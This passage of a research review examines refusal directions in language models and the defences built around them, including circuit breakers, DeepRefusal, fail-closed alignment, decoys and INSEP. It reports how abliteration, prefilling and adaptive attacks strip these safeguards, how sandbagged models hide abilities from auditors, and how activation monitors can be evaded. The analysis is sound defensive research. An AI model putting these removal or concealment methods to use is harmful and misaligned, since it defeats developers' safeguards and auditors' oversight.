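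Developers may be able to repair some of this damage. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* describes a way to find a single harmful component in a steering vector. Removing that component restored the model's safety, even against types of attack that were not used to find it, and kept most of the vector's intended effect. The method is harder to apply to Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors, which have no intended effect to preserve, but it would suit a company that wants to steer its own model.

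These side effects are also a reason not to treat every effective direction as a feature. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the same vector could work well on some inputs and produce the opposite of the desired behaviour on others. Hewitt reported in November 2026 that one vector can steer four tasks at four strengths. If a vector's effect depends so much on its strength, controlling refusal at one strength doesn't prove that it represents only refusal. This matters to a developer who wants to use the vector as a monitor, though it may not matter to someone who removes it.

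### What the direction saves an attacker

Anyone with a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing, so a legible refusal direction helps an attacker only to the extent that using it takes less effort than further training.

Removing the refusal direction saves an attacker some money and skill. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues could remove refusal from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $5 of computing, without a training run. They also needed only harmful requests, whereas training a model on malicious examples requires harmful answers as well. But the need for harmful answers was never a strong barrier, since further training can weaken safeguards even on harmless data.

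Removing safeguards through training seems to do similar damage to a model. Earlier studies cited by Arditi and colleagues did this with little loss of general ability, and one found the same drop in TruthfulQA scores. Arditi and colleagues concluded that their method only "marginally lowers the bar" for misuse of open weights. Researchers have an interest in believing this about their own publication, but the conclusion fits a study described by the University of Waterloo, in which people could tamper with all 21 open-weight models.

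Removing a model's refusals does not always make it more useful to an attacker. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) discusses abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it can no longer express a refusal direction. It cites an experiment by David and Gervais with security agents, in which removing safeguards greatly improved performance in some model families and worsened it in others. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared five newer open-weight models with their predecessors and found that abliteration had become harder in some cases and easier in others.

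Legibility would matter for people who can only send prompts if it helped someone with an open model design inputs that also worked on other models. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger and colleagues (2025) used knowledge of models' internals to design attacks made through the input. Making such attacks easier would be a more serious harm than making editing easier, because further training on one's own copy of a model doesn't affect a closed model. Arditi and colleagues were unsure how well jailbreaks designed on open models transfer to closed ones.

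Removing refusal also has a use in defence. A model that almost never gives a certain harmful answer may still give it sometimes when millions of people use it, and a tester could sample answers for a long time without seeing one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes testers who partly remove the refusal direction from a copy of the model, which then produces harmful answers more often. To estimate the risk in the original model, they can weight each harmful answer y by

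p(y) / q(y),

where p is its probability in the original and q its probability in the weakened copy. Suppose the copy gives a particular answer once in 100 attempts and the original once in a million. The weight is then 0.0001, and the average over many attempts is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, which is the right figure for the original. The tester would need hundreds of attempts to see the answer a few times, instead of millions.

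## Training defences that target located representations

Adding the refusal direction to every activation makes a model refuse almost all requests, including harmless ones. Developers can be more selective by using what they know about activations to train the model. Training changes the weights once, so nothing extra has to run afterwards, and the protection covers everyone who uses the model, including people who download it and don't modify it.

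Some of these defences depend on knowing what a particular direction in the model's activations represents. Others alter activations using only examples of harmful and harmless text, so their success would not be evidence that legibility helps defenders.

### Circuit breakers

Ordinary refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, so once a jailbreak gets a model past the opening, little prevents the model from finishing a harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed disrupting the activations that occur while the model writes such an answer. They reasoned that these activations do not depend on which jailbreak led to them, so a developer would not have to anticipate every jailbreak.

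The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set consists of harmful answers. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests that prompted these answers, because a request would have triggered refusal before the model reached the state they wanted to change. The retain set consists of text that the model should keep processing as before, such as ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, refusals of harmful requests.

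Each text then goes through two copies of the model, the original with its weights fixed and a copy with a small number of additional, trainable weights. For text from the circuit breaker set, the penalty is

L₁ = max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where h is the original's activation, h′ is the copy's, and cos is their cosine similarity. For the retain set, the penalty is the distance between the two activations:

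L₂ = ‖h − h′‖

At step t of T, training minimises α(1 − t/2T)L₁ + α(t/2T)L₂, where α is a constant. Almost all the weight is at first on L₁, the penalty that diverts harmful activations, but by the end the two penalties have equal weight.

Suppose a harmful sentence gives h = (3, 4) in the original model and h′ = (4, 3) in the copy. Their cosine similarity is 24/25, so the penalty is 0.96. If training changes h′ to (4, −3), the similarity and the penalty both fall to zero. For a harmless sentence whose activation moved from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), the penalty would be 0.5. The formula penalises a harmful activation for pointing in its original direction but does not specify where it should end up, and the diverted model often writes nonsense. Zou and colleagues considered sending harmful activations towards the refusal direction instead, but left that for later work.

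The first published results for circuit breakers, in June 2024, looked very strong. The average attack success rate across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent for Mistral 7B and from 38.1 to 3.8 percent for Llama 3 8B. Scores on a conversation test fell by less than 0.1 out of 10. A version of Mistral trained against one attack did worse on both measures, with an average attack success rate of 31.7 percent and a loss of 1.6 points on the conversation test. But with circuit breakers, Llama 3 needlessly refused 6.2 percent of ordinary requests, up from 2.2 percent.

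The protection also depended on the harmful text in the training set. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model was most robust in categories close to the one it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to the others better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Developers still have to anticipate the kinds of harm they want to prevent, even if they may not have to anticipate specific jailbreaks.

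Zou and colleagues also used the same two sets to train a probe that stopped an answer as soon as it detected harm. A small nonlinear probe had an average ASR of 14.3 percent on Mistral and 6.8 percent on Llama 3, fairly close to the 11.2 and 3.1 percent for circuit breakers. The attackers in this test did not know about the probe, so the comparison probably makes it look stronger than it is.

### How circuit breakers fared later

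Later tests of circuit breakers range from almost complete success to complete failure. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) prepared attacks with full access to an undefended Llama 2 model, and these broke the version with circuit breakers on only 10 of 520 requests. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B cut the ASR of one attack from 82 to 6 percent and of another from 84 to 32 percent, but the two attacks combined still succeeded 78 percent of the time. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) achieved an ASR of 100 percent on the original Mistral and Llama models with circuit breakers, where Zou and colleagues had measured 15.7 and 9.6 percent for the same kind of attack. Schwinn and Geisler consider the access they used unrealistic for closed models. *The Attacker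 Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also reached 100 percent, with an adaptive attack on a standard set of harmful requests.

These figures are compatible because the lowest comes from attacks prepared on a different version of the model, while the highest come from attackers who adapted their methods to the defended model. Circuit breakers seem to hinder people who reuse existing jailbreaks much more than people with the time and skill to develop their own.

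Adaptive attacks also broke most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, succeeding more than 90 percent of the time, although the majority of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues blame training on a fixed set of examples, which they say does not generalise to new attacks. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks. This is a little unfair, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers to avoid depending on particular attacks, but their set of answers was also fixed. According to Nasr and colleagues, the only adversarial training that gave meaningful robustness in image classification was the kind that searches for new attacks during training.

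### Adversarial training on activations

Searching for new jailbreaks at every step of training takes a lot of computation, because there are so many possible prompts and testing each one requires running the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a faster method that attacks the activations instead of the text. Each training prompt comes with a harmless completion y and a harmful completion ỹ. For each prompt, an algorithm looks for a change δ to the activations, no larger than a set limit, that makes ỹ as likely as possible. The developer then adjusts the weights to make y likely despite δ, and repeats the process on the next examples.

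Latent adversarial training needs examples of harmful text but doesn't need a legible direction. The algorithm finds δ by following gradients, so nobody has to know what δ represents, and δ can be different for every prompt.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, argue that the most damaging change is nearly always the same one, and that it amounts to removing the refusal direction. If so, the search is unnecessary. They took harmful requests that had succeeded against three models with the help of four kinds of jailbreak, and compared the activations with and without the jailbreak. On average, each kind of jailbreak shifted the activations in roughly the opposite direction to refusal, and the match was far closer than chance would explain. They then reran the successful jailbreaks with the strength of the refusal direction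 reset to its average for harmful requests without a jailbreak. Nearly all of the jailbreaks failed, and the quality of the models' writing did not suffer.

Their defence, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is missing. If r is the refusal direction with length 1, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (r · h)r + mr,

where m is the average strength of the direction in harmless requests. If that average is 2 and a harmful request scores 5, the request's score becomes 2 instead of zero. Yu and colleagues included m because simply setting the score to zero had degraded the model in early trials, possibly because zero was an unusual value for it. They recalculate r for every batch of training examples, since the direction can move as the weights change.

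Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT made all three models more robust against a range of attacks and used much less compute than other adversarial training methods. However, Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, kept the idea of training without the refusal direction but changed how to apply it. Their method, DeepRefusal, calculates the direction once, before training, and then removes it at random:

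h′ = h − QM(r · h)r

Q is drawn separately for each layer, and M for each layer and token. Each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and training removes the direction only where both are 1. With p = 0.5, that is about a quarter of the layer and token positions. The model has to learn to refuse even though the direction may be missing at any layer and token.

DeepRefusal has another component that does not use the direction. Some of the training answers begin with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, and the model learns to turn them into refusals. Xie and colleagues tested the two components separately and together on Llama 3 8B, which lets us see what the legible direction contributed. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

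| Training | Gradient attack | Attack of an unfamiliar type | Refusal direction removed | Attacker supplies the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 62.0 | 58.8 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| With harmful openings | 50.0 | 46.7 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| With random removal of the direction | 50.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 83.7 |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Random removal protected the model almost completely against attackers who remove the refusal direction, as expected, since it had trained for this. The fall from 58.8 to 5.2 percent on the unfamiliar attack is more impressive, because that attack works through the prompt. Against the gradient attack, neither component did much alone, but together they reduced its success to 2 percent. The results come from one fairly small model, and the gradient attack was tested on only 100 requests, but they are some of the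 clearest evidence that knowing the refusal direction can help a developer stop jailbreaks.

The defence also seems to depend on the developer using the right direction in training. When Xie and colleagues used a different direction for each layer, attacks that removed the refusal direction after training still succeeded 77.4 percent of the time. When they recalculated the direction during training, as ReFAT does, the attacks succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. They had found that the recalculated direction was unstable and often no longer controlled refusal.

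Removing the direction more often during training protected the model better but also made it refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. As p rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the success rate of attacks that remove the direction fell from 73.5 to 3.3 percent, while the refusal rate on these harmless requests rose from 23.5 to 28.5 percent. At p = 1, the attacks never succeeded, but the model refused half of the harmless requests.

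DeepRefusal usually did better than circuit breakers. Xie and colleagues took the refusal direction from the original Llama 3 and removed it from the defended versions. The circuit-breaker version then complied with 48.0 percent of harmful requests, and the DeepRefusal version with 0.4 percent. On Llama 2, removing each defended model's own refusal direction succeeded 66.0 percent of the time against circuit breakers and 36.9 percent against DeepRefusal, so neither defence was safe. On Mistral, the unfamiliar attack defeated DeepRefusal 73.5 percent of the time and circuit breakers 15.4 percent. DeepRefusal also refused more harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on Llama 3, at 29.0 percent compared with 16.5 percent for circuit breakers.

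Xie and colleagues criticise circuit breakers for lowering Llama 3's score on a mathematics test from 75.44 to 42.84, but the lower figure is probably a mistake. They report the same score for Mistral with circuit breakers, and the two models' MMLU scores are also identical, at 58.82. Someone seems to have copied Mistral's results into Llama 3's row. Zou and colleagues found that Llama 3's average over six tests, including the mathematics test, fell by only half a point. A loss of nearly 33 points on that test alone would have lowered the average by more than 5.

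### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, meaning that a model complies with harmful requests when its refusal mechanism fails, whereas a fail-closed model would still refuse. They confirmed in four models that removing the standard refusal direction sharply raises the attack success rate (ASR). All six kinds of jailbreak they tested also reduced the activations' alignment with that direction, by up to 83 percent. Any other refusal directions in these models evidently do not take over when the main one fails.

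ReFAT and DeepRefusal train a model to cope without one direction. Coalson and Hong wanted a model with several independent ways to refuse, any of which would be enough. Their training repeats three steps:

1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction, along with those from all earlier rounds, from every activation while the model processes harmful requests.
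3. Train the model to refuse under these conditions. On harmless requests, remove nothing and keep the model's output probabilities close to those of the original.

Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (2, 1, 2) and the search finds the direction (1, 0, 0). With that direction removed, the model has to learn to refuse using only (0, 1, 2). If the next search finds (0, 1, 0), only (0, 0, 2) is left. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the model still has many to use after the ten rounds that Coalson and Hong ran. The training data were 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, and the model itself wrote nearly all the answers.

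Training had to remove the earlier directions as well as the latest one. When it removed only the latest, Llama 3 8B also acquired several directions that could cause refusal, but removing all ten directions found in training then raised the attack success rate from 0 to 97 percent. After training with cumulative removal, the rate rose only to 1 percent. The number of refusal directions therefore matters much less than whether each one can cause refusal without the others.

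Jailbreaks had trouble suppressing all of the directions. The first five were active when Llama 3 read harmful requests, and jailbreaks weakened them by 10 to 58 percent. Two of the attacks weakened the first two directions by more than half but had less effect on the next three.

The last five directions were barely active, even on plain harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds moved refusal into nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions cannot find. If so, the developer has used a legible refusal mechanism to build one that is partly illegible. The model is harder to attack, but its developer is also less able to measure or adjust how it refuses.

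### How the defences compare

Coalson and Hong tested their method on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They compared it with latent adversarial training, DeepRefusal, refusal training with harmful openings, and continuous adversarial training, which disturbs the numbers that represent the input tokens. The table gives averages in percent, some calculated here from the results for each model. The tests with the refusal direction removed cover only four of the models. The last column gives roughly how many times training runs the model forwards and backwards for each weight update.

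| Defence | Uses a refusal direction? | ASR over six jailbreaks | ASR with refusal direction removed | Harmless requests answered | Runs per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.4 | 75.4 | 95.4 | – |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | No | 11.1 | 12.1 | 77.8 | 1 |
| Continuous adversarial training | No | 4.5 | 5.5 | 70.5 | 11 |
| Latent adversarial training | No | 2.1 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 11 |
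| DeepRefusal | Yes | 3.3 | 11.8 | 76.9 | 1 |
| Fail-closed alignment | Yes | 1.6 | 2.5 | 88.5 | 2 |

Fail-closed alignment has the lowest ASR, but its lead over latent adversarial training is less than half a percentage point and not statistically significant (p = 0.051). Latent adversarial training did better on two of the five models. Fail-closed alignment also had a small advantage because Coalson and Hong kept the best of its ten rounds for each model, judged by ASR on separate requests under five of the six jailbreaks. They ran the other defences with published models or recommended settings.

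The difference in needless refusals is larger. The 88.5 percent combines results on 1,000 ordinary requests and 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The fail-closed models answered 97.5 percent of the ordinary requests and 79.6 percent of the dangerous-sounding questions, while models with latent adversarial training answered 94.0 and 61.2 percent, respectively. On Granite 4.1 8B, a newer model from IBM, DeepRefusal had an ASR of 0.7 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for fail-closed alignment, but it answered only 64.9 percent of harmless requests, while fail-closed alignment answered 99.8 percent.

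The comparison omits circuit breakers, so it is unclear whether fail-closed alignment improves on them. The 1.6 percent figure is also not a reliable estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed. Three of the six jailbreaks searched for weaknesses in each defended model, which is a harder test than reusing old prompts, but nobody designed them to defeat this particular defence. Circuit breakers also had a single-digit attack success rate before Nasr and colleagues tried an adaptive attack.

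Coalson and Hong's other tests show some weaknesses in fail-closed alignment. When an attacker could make up to 7,200 attempts at each request, the ASR was 14 percent on Llama 2 7B and 12 percent on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 98 and 82 percent for the undefended models. On Gemma, though, both DeepRefusal and latent adversarial training did slightly better. When the attacker could write the start of the model's answer, fail-closed alignment lowered the average ASR over the five models from 49.6 to 21.7 percent, but the ASR on Llama 3 8B stayed above 83 percent. Anyone running an open-weight model can write the start of its answers, and some companies have allowed their customers to do the same with closed models. DeepRefusal's training on harmful openings addresses this problem, and a developer could presumably add it to fail-closed alignment.

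### What the legible direction adds

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training need harmful text but not an identified direction. Circuit breakers came out of research on how models represent concepts, so they might not exist without interpretability, but a developer could apply them to a model whose activations nobody could interpret. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment need the refusal direction, and Xie and colleagues describe their method as fundamentally dependent on it.

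The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because researchers also calculate the refusal direction from examples of harmful and harmless text. The methods differ in whether they would still work with the wrong direction. When Xie and colleagues located the refusal direction less accurately, DeepRefusal largely failed to defend against its removal. Fail-closed alignment depended less on an accurate direction. When Coalson and Hong replaced their search with a simple difference between average activations, the ASR on Gemma 2 2B stayed low, at 0.9 percent, but general accuracy fell by 5.1 points. They suggest that the cruder direction overlapped with harmless concepts, which the training then damaged.

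Another experiment by Coalson and Hong shows that the refusal direction itself matters, not just any disturbance of the activations. One jailbreak succeeded 82 percent of the time against a version of Gemma 2 9B that had gone through refusal training with harmful openings. The jailbreak reduced the activation along the refusal direction by 96.4 percent. Restoring the direction while the model was answering cut the ASR to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80 percent. Restoring the direction would not make a good defence in ordinary use, since the developer would first have to know which requests were harmful. But the result explains why training a model to do without the direction might work.

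Even so, methods that need no legible direction have come close to the same robustness. Latent adversarial training almost matched fail-closed alignment against jailbreaks. Continuous adversarial training withstood removal of the refusal direction better than DeepRefusal did, although it never used that direction in training. On this evidence, legibility mostly adds efficiency. Fail-closed alignment needs less than a fifth as much computing per update as either kind of adversarial training, and the resulting models refuse fewer harmless requests. The drop in refusals may come partly from other parts of the method, such as training on the model's own answers. When Coalson and Hong used ready-made answers instead, the model refused more harmless requests and the ASR nearly doubled. Repeating the ten rounds with random directions instead of refusal directions would show how much the legible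 direction contributes.

These gains go mainly to developers whose users can only send prompts, and to people who run an open model without trying to remove its safeguards. Someone who wants to strip the safeguards from their own copy loses the easiest method but can still train the model further. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude further training from their study, and the six jailbreaks in Coalson and Hong's comparison all work through the prompt. Training a model to stop refusing might take longer if it has ten independent ways to refuse instead of one, or a few hundred harmful examples might undo all ten together.

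## Defences that make refusal harder to locate

Fail-closed alignment may leave part of a model's refusal mechanism unreadable as a side effect, but other defences reduce legibility on purpose. Abliteration needs an estimate of the refusal direction, usually the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. If that difference is spread out, disguised or misleading, removing it should leave more of the refusal intact. Researchers use the same comparison to study refusal, so these defences may hinder their work too.

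### Longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. They had another model write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal included a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They trained three chat models on a mix of these and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers, then removed the most damaging refusal direction they found in each trained model.

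| Model | Refusals after abliteration, ordinary version | Refusals after abliteration, extended-refusal version | MMLU points lost through the training | Further MMLU points lost through abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 1.3 | 5.2 |

The ordinary models remained fully coherent after abliteration, but the share of coherent answers from the extended-refusal models fell to 89–99 percent. This drop and the larger MMLU losses in two of the models suggest that refusal had become harder to separate from the models' other abilities. An attacker who understood the defence would still have to accept that damage.

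It is less clear that the length of the refusals was responsible. The ordinary models had no extra training, so any extra training on refusals might have helped. A fairer comparison would train them on short refusals of the same requests. The judge also labelled answers only as safe or unsafe, so a model that wrote the neutral overview and then stopped could count as refusing.

Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the result by the distance between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which abliteration reduced less in the extended-refusal models. But distance alone evidently does not determine refusal, because after abliteration it was still larger in the ordinary Llama model (83) than in the extended-refusal one (61), and the ordinary model refused far less often.

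The researchers recalculated the direction for each defended model, which is better than reusing an old one. But they didn't design an attack specifically for this defence, such as one that removes several directions at once. The defence also makes every refusal longer, which users may find tiresome.

### Refusal aliases

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) listed two defences that edit a model's weights without retraining it. The simpler one, *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), changes the parts of each layer that write the refusal signal into the residual stream so that they write a random vector, the alias, instead. It then changes the parts that read the residual stream so that they respond to the alias as they used to respond to the original signal. For instance, a layer that would have written (2, 0) might write (0.6, −0.8), and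 later layers would respond to that vector as a refusal signal.

Truong measured refusal with a score that rises as a model refuses more strongly and can be negative. After abliteration, Llama 3 8B scored 5.7 without aliases and 7.8 with them. The aliases lowered its MMLU score by 0.35 points and its score on a mathematics test by 1.4. They improved the refusal score more on Gemma 2 9B, from −16.0 to −1.3, but the model had scored 7.2 before abliteration, so much of its refusal was still gone. They also lowered its mathematics score from 56.2 to 33.6 percent.

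Truong tested only one kind of attack, which recalculated the direction after the defence was in place but did not use knowledge of the aliases. Truong acknowledges that aliases make refusal harder to locate but do not strengthen it. They are also useless if an attacker can get the original weights, so a developer has to apply them before the first release.

A later test by other researchers was discouraging. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared seven defences under five attacks, using a combined score:

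(1 − harm) × (worst of three behaviour scores) × (share of MMLU retained)

The behaviour scores are the share of answers that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse. On Qwen2.5 7B, aliases reduced average harm to 0.06, but only 53 percent of answers addressed the question and the model kept 85 percent of its MMLU score. Its overall score is therefore 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85, or about 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. Across the models tested, the average was 0.378 with aliases and 0.469 with no defence. Aliases made some models less harmful mainly by making them worse at answering any question. Brugere and colleagues used default settings, whereas Truong had searched for good settings for each model, so the comparison may somewhat understate how well aliases work.

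### Decoys

The other ICML defence, *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026), leaves the refusal signal where it is and adds a larger one to mislead anyone looking for it. It repurposes a few little-used neurons in each chosen layer so that they respond to the refusal signal by writing a strong signal, the decoy, in a perpendicular direction. The decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so tripling the refusal signal makes the decoy about nine times as large.

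Suppose the first number in an activation represents refusal and the second represents the decoy. Without a decoy, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests might be (3, 0), which lies entirely along the refusal direction. With a decoy, it might be (3, 12), which gives an estimated direction of about (0.24, 0.97). Removing this direction from the refusal-only activation (3, 0) leaves (2.8, −0.7), so nearly all of the refusal remains. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much the estimated direction can overlap with the refusal direction, and that limit falls as the decoy gets stronger.

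However, refusal may not survive even when the overlap is small. Removing the same direction from (3, 12), where both signals are present in their average proportions, would remove both completely. Real models are nonlinear and contain the two signals in varying proportions, so experiments are needed to show whether decoys work.

In those experiments, the defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of standard abliteration from between 66 and 91 percent to 8 percent or less in six model families. Each setting took about two minutes to try on one processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for defences that retrain the model. Llama 3 8B lost 1.3 points on MMLU and half a point out of 10 on a conversation test. It also answered slightly fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, though a further edit corrected this.

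Muhamed and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about their defence, which neither Truong nor Abu Shairah and colleagues did. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker can inspect the defended weights and adapt, but does not have the original weights and does no further training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3 8B in percent. It includes representation bending, a defence that reshapes a model's activations through training.

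| Defence | Standard abliteration | Automated search for an effective edit | Adaptive attack, worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 |
| Representation bending | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 |

The rise from 1.8 to 65 percent shows how much the protection depended on the attacker using the expected method. The attack did damage the model, which then scored 5.8 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.9 for the original. The trained defences in the last column did little better or worse, so a developer loses little by choosing decoys, which take two minutes to add. Representation bending was much stronger against the automated search, however. Muhamed and colleagues suspect that training entangles refusal with many parameters, while a small edit is easier to single out.

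Developers can also spread the decoy signal over several directions, in case attackers remove more than one. If the total strength is fixed at B, each of k equal decoys has strength B/√k, so four decoys are each half as strong as a single decoy would be. As a result, an attack that removes one direction succeeded 27 percent of the time when the neurons were divided into four groups, compared with 10 percent when they formed one group.

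Just moving the refusal signal seems to hide it poorly. Muhamed and colleagues tried several linear ways of moving it, and attackers who recalculated the refusal direction succeeded 68 to 92 percent of the time. The comparison did not include aliases, but they also rely on fixed linear changes.

Decoys gave some protection against attackers who can only send prompts. They reduced the success rate of one gradient attack from 27.7 to 1.7 percent, but reduced that of another attack, which works through the meaning of the request, only from 55.1 to 37.5 percent.

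### Making harmful and harmless requests look alike

Brugere and colleagues went further and trained the difference itself away. Their defence, INSEP, measures how well the refusal direction separates the two kinds of request:

separability = (difference between the averages)² / (sum of the variances)

If harmless requests average 1 along the direction and harmful ones average 5, each with a variance of 1, the separability is 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 2.5 and 3.5, the separability falls to 0.5, and the direction becomes much less useful to anyone who calculates it. Other parts of the training preserve the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless requests.

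INSEP had the best average score on each of the eight models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Its overall average was 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the next best defence, circuit breakers. But the attackers estimated their directions from requests much like those used in training, and Brugere and colleagues did not test an attack that searched for a new direction on the defended model. Decoys looked similarly strong before their designers tried an adaptive attack.

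These defences do not hinder someone who trains the model further. Brugere and colleagues trained a small Llama model on harmful examples for 100 steps, and with every defence they tried, its harm score ended within 0.07 of the undefended model's 0.727. With INSEP, it was 0.717. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that people with the weights could defeat two safeguards designed to resist further training without doing any training themselves, raising the ASR from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. A developer releasing open weights would therefore have to defend against both kinds of attack.

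### What auditors lose

An auditor who tests a model for dangerous abilities faces some of the same obstacles as an attacker. The model may be sandbagging (concealing what it can do), and the auditor may need to alter its activations to find out. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied this in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, using models that answered multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They compared activations with and without honest behaviour to find a direction, then set the activation's strength along that direction to its value when the model is honest.

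In one small model, the strength was about −28 when the ability was locked and 68 when it was unlocked, and correct answers returned only above roughly 30. Across eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap between locked and honest performance. A direction found with school science questions also worked on questions about hazardous biology, so the auditor didn't need examples of the dangerous knowledge. Legibility clearly helps people who oversee models here.

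Le and colleagues then applied circuit breaking, which diverts selected activations, to a locked model. The method had recovered 99 percent of the ability on the plain lock, but now it recovered none (measured at −11 percent). Further training recovered at most 19 percent. The model still had the ability, since it answered almost as well as before when given the password.

The auditor's method failed because it makes a fixed change, while the circuit-broken model diverts its activations again on every run. Le and colleagues tried a more elaborate correction that restored the activations almost exactly where they applied it, but later layers diverted them again and performance did not improve. An auditor who saw only the poor answers could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability. An auditor who scored only the letter the model chose could instead overestimate the recovery. On a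 circuit-broken model released by other researchers, the method seemed to recover 89 percent of the ability by that measure, but much of the text was incoherent, and only 35 percent counted as coherent recovery.

Auditors still have options, since stronger attacks have broken circuit breakers in other settings. When Le and colleagues removed the weights that circuit breaking had added, the original refusal mechanism returned and their method was usable again. An honest developer that obscures a model before release could likewise keep the original and let auditors examine it, which would be simpler than attacking the defence. But the developer has most reason to guard that copy, and outsiders who get only the released weights would not benefit.

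A defence that obscures refusal may still leave a monitor with useful information. A decoy is strong when the refusal signal is strong, so a direction that is useless for removing refusal could still help an honest operator detect harmful requests, unless a jailbreak had already suppressed the refusal signal. INSEP makes the same direction less informative for operators as well as attackers. The model must still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, because it refuses the former and answers the latter, but an operator would have to look elsewhere for the difference.

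### Hiding and redundancy

Hiding a model's refusal mechanism protects the model only while attackers don't know where the mechanism is or how to find it. The protection doesn't depend on secrecy if the mechanism is redundant, meaning that several parts can each cause a refusal.

The difference between hiding a refusal mechanism and making it redundant matters most once people share what they find. Suppose 300 people search independently for a hidden mechanism, and each has a 1 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Anyone who succeeds can publish an altered copy of the model for the others to use. Publishing the location of one redundant part would achieve much less, and removing every part might damage the model so badly that few people would want it.

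Aliases are a form of hiding, as Truong's own description implies. Decoys are too, since they leave the original refusal mechanism in place. INSEP hides the mechanism from one estimation method, but it might also have moved refusal into other structures. Extended refusal aims at something closer to redundancy, and the damage that abliteration did to models trained with it is a hopeful sign, but a spread-out signal is not necessarily redundant.

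One way to tell hidden refusal from redundant refusal is to give the attacker everything the defender knows, including the refusal directions. The attacker should then be able to remove refusal that was only hidden, but redundant refusal should still work after losing any one part. Under fail-closed alignment, refusal survived the removal of all ten known directions, though part of that protection may come from hiding, since nobody had located what remained.

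## Tests of monitors that read activations

A monitor may still catch a jailbreak that gets past a model's refusal. A monitor that reads activations leaves the model unchanged and raises an alarm when a probe detects signs of harm. When Zou and colleagues compared a probe with circuit breakers, the attackers did not know the probe was there. Attackers who know about a monitor can evade it much more successfully, depending on what they can see.

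### From probe to monitor

Real conversations about dangerous subjects are scarce, so developers often have another language model write the labelled examples for a probe. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how many examples are required. It evaluated probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Gemma 3 27B, 80 synthetic conversations brought a probe for harmful replies within a few hundredths of its best result. A probe for whether the model had followed the user's instructions needed several times as many.

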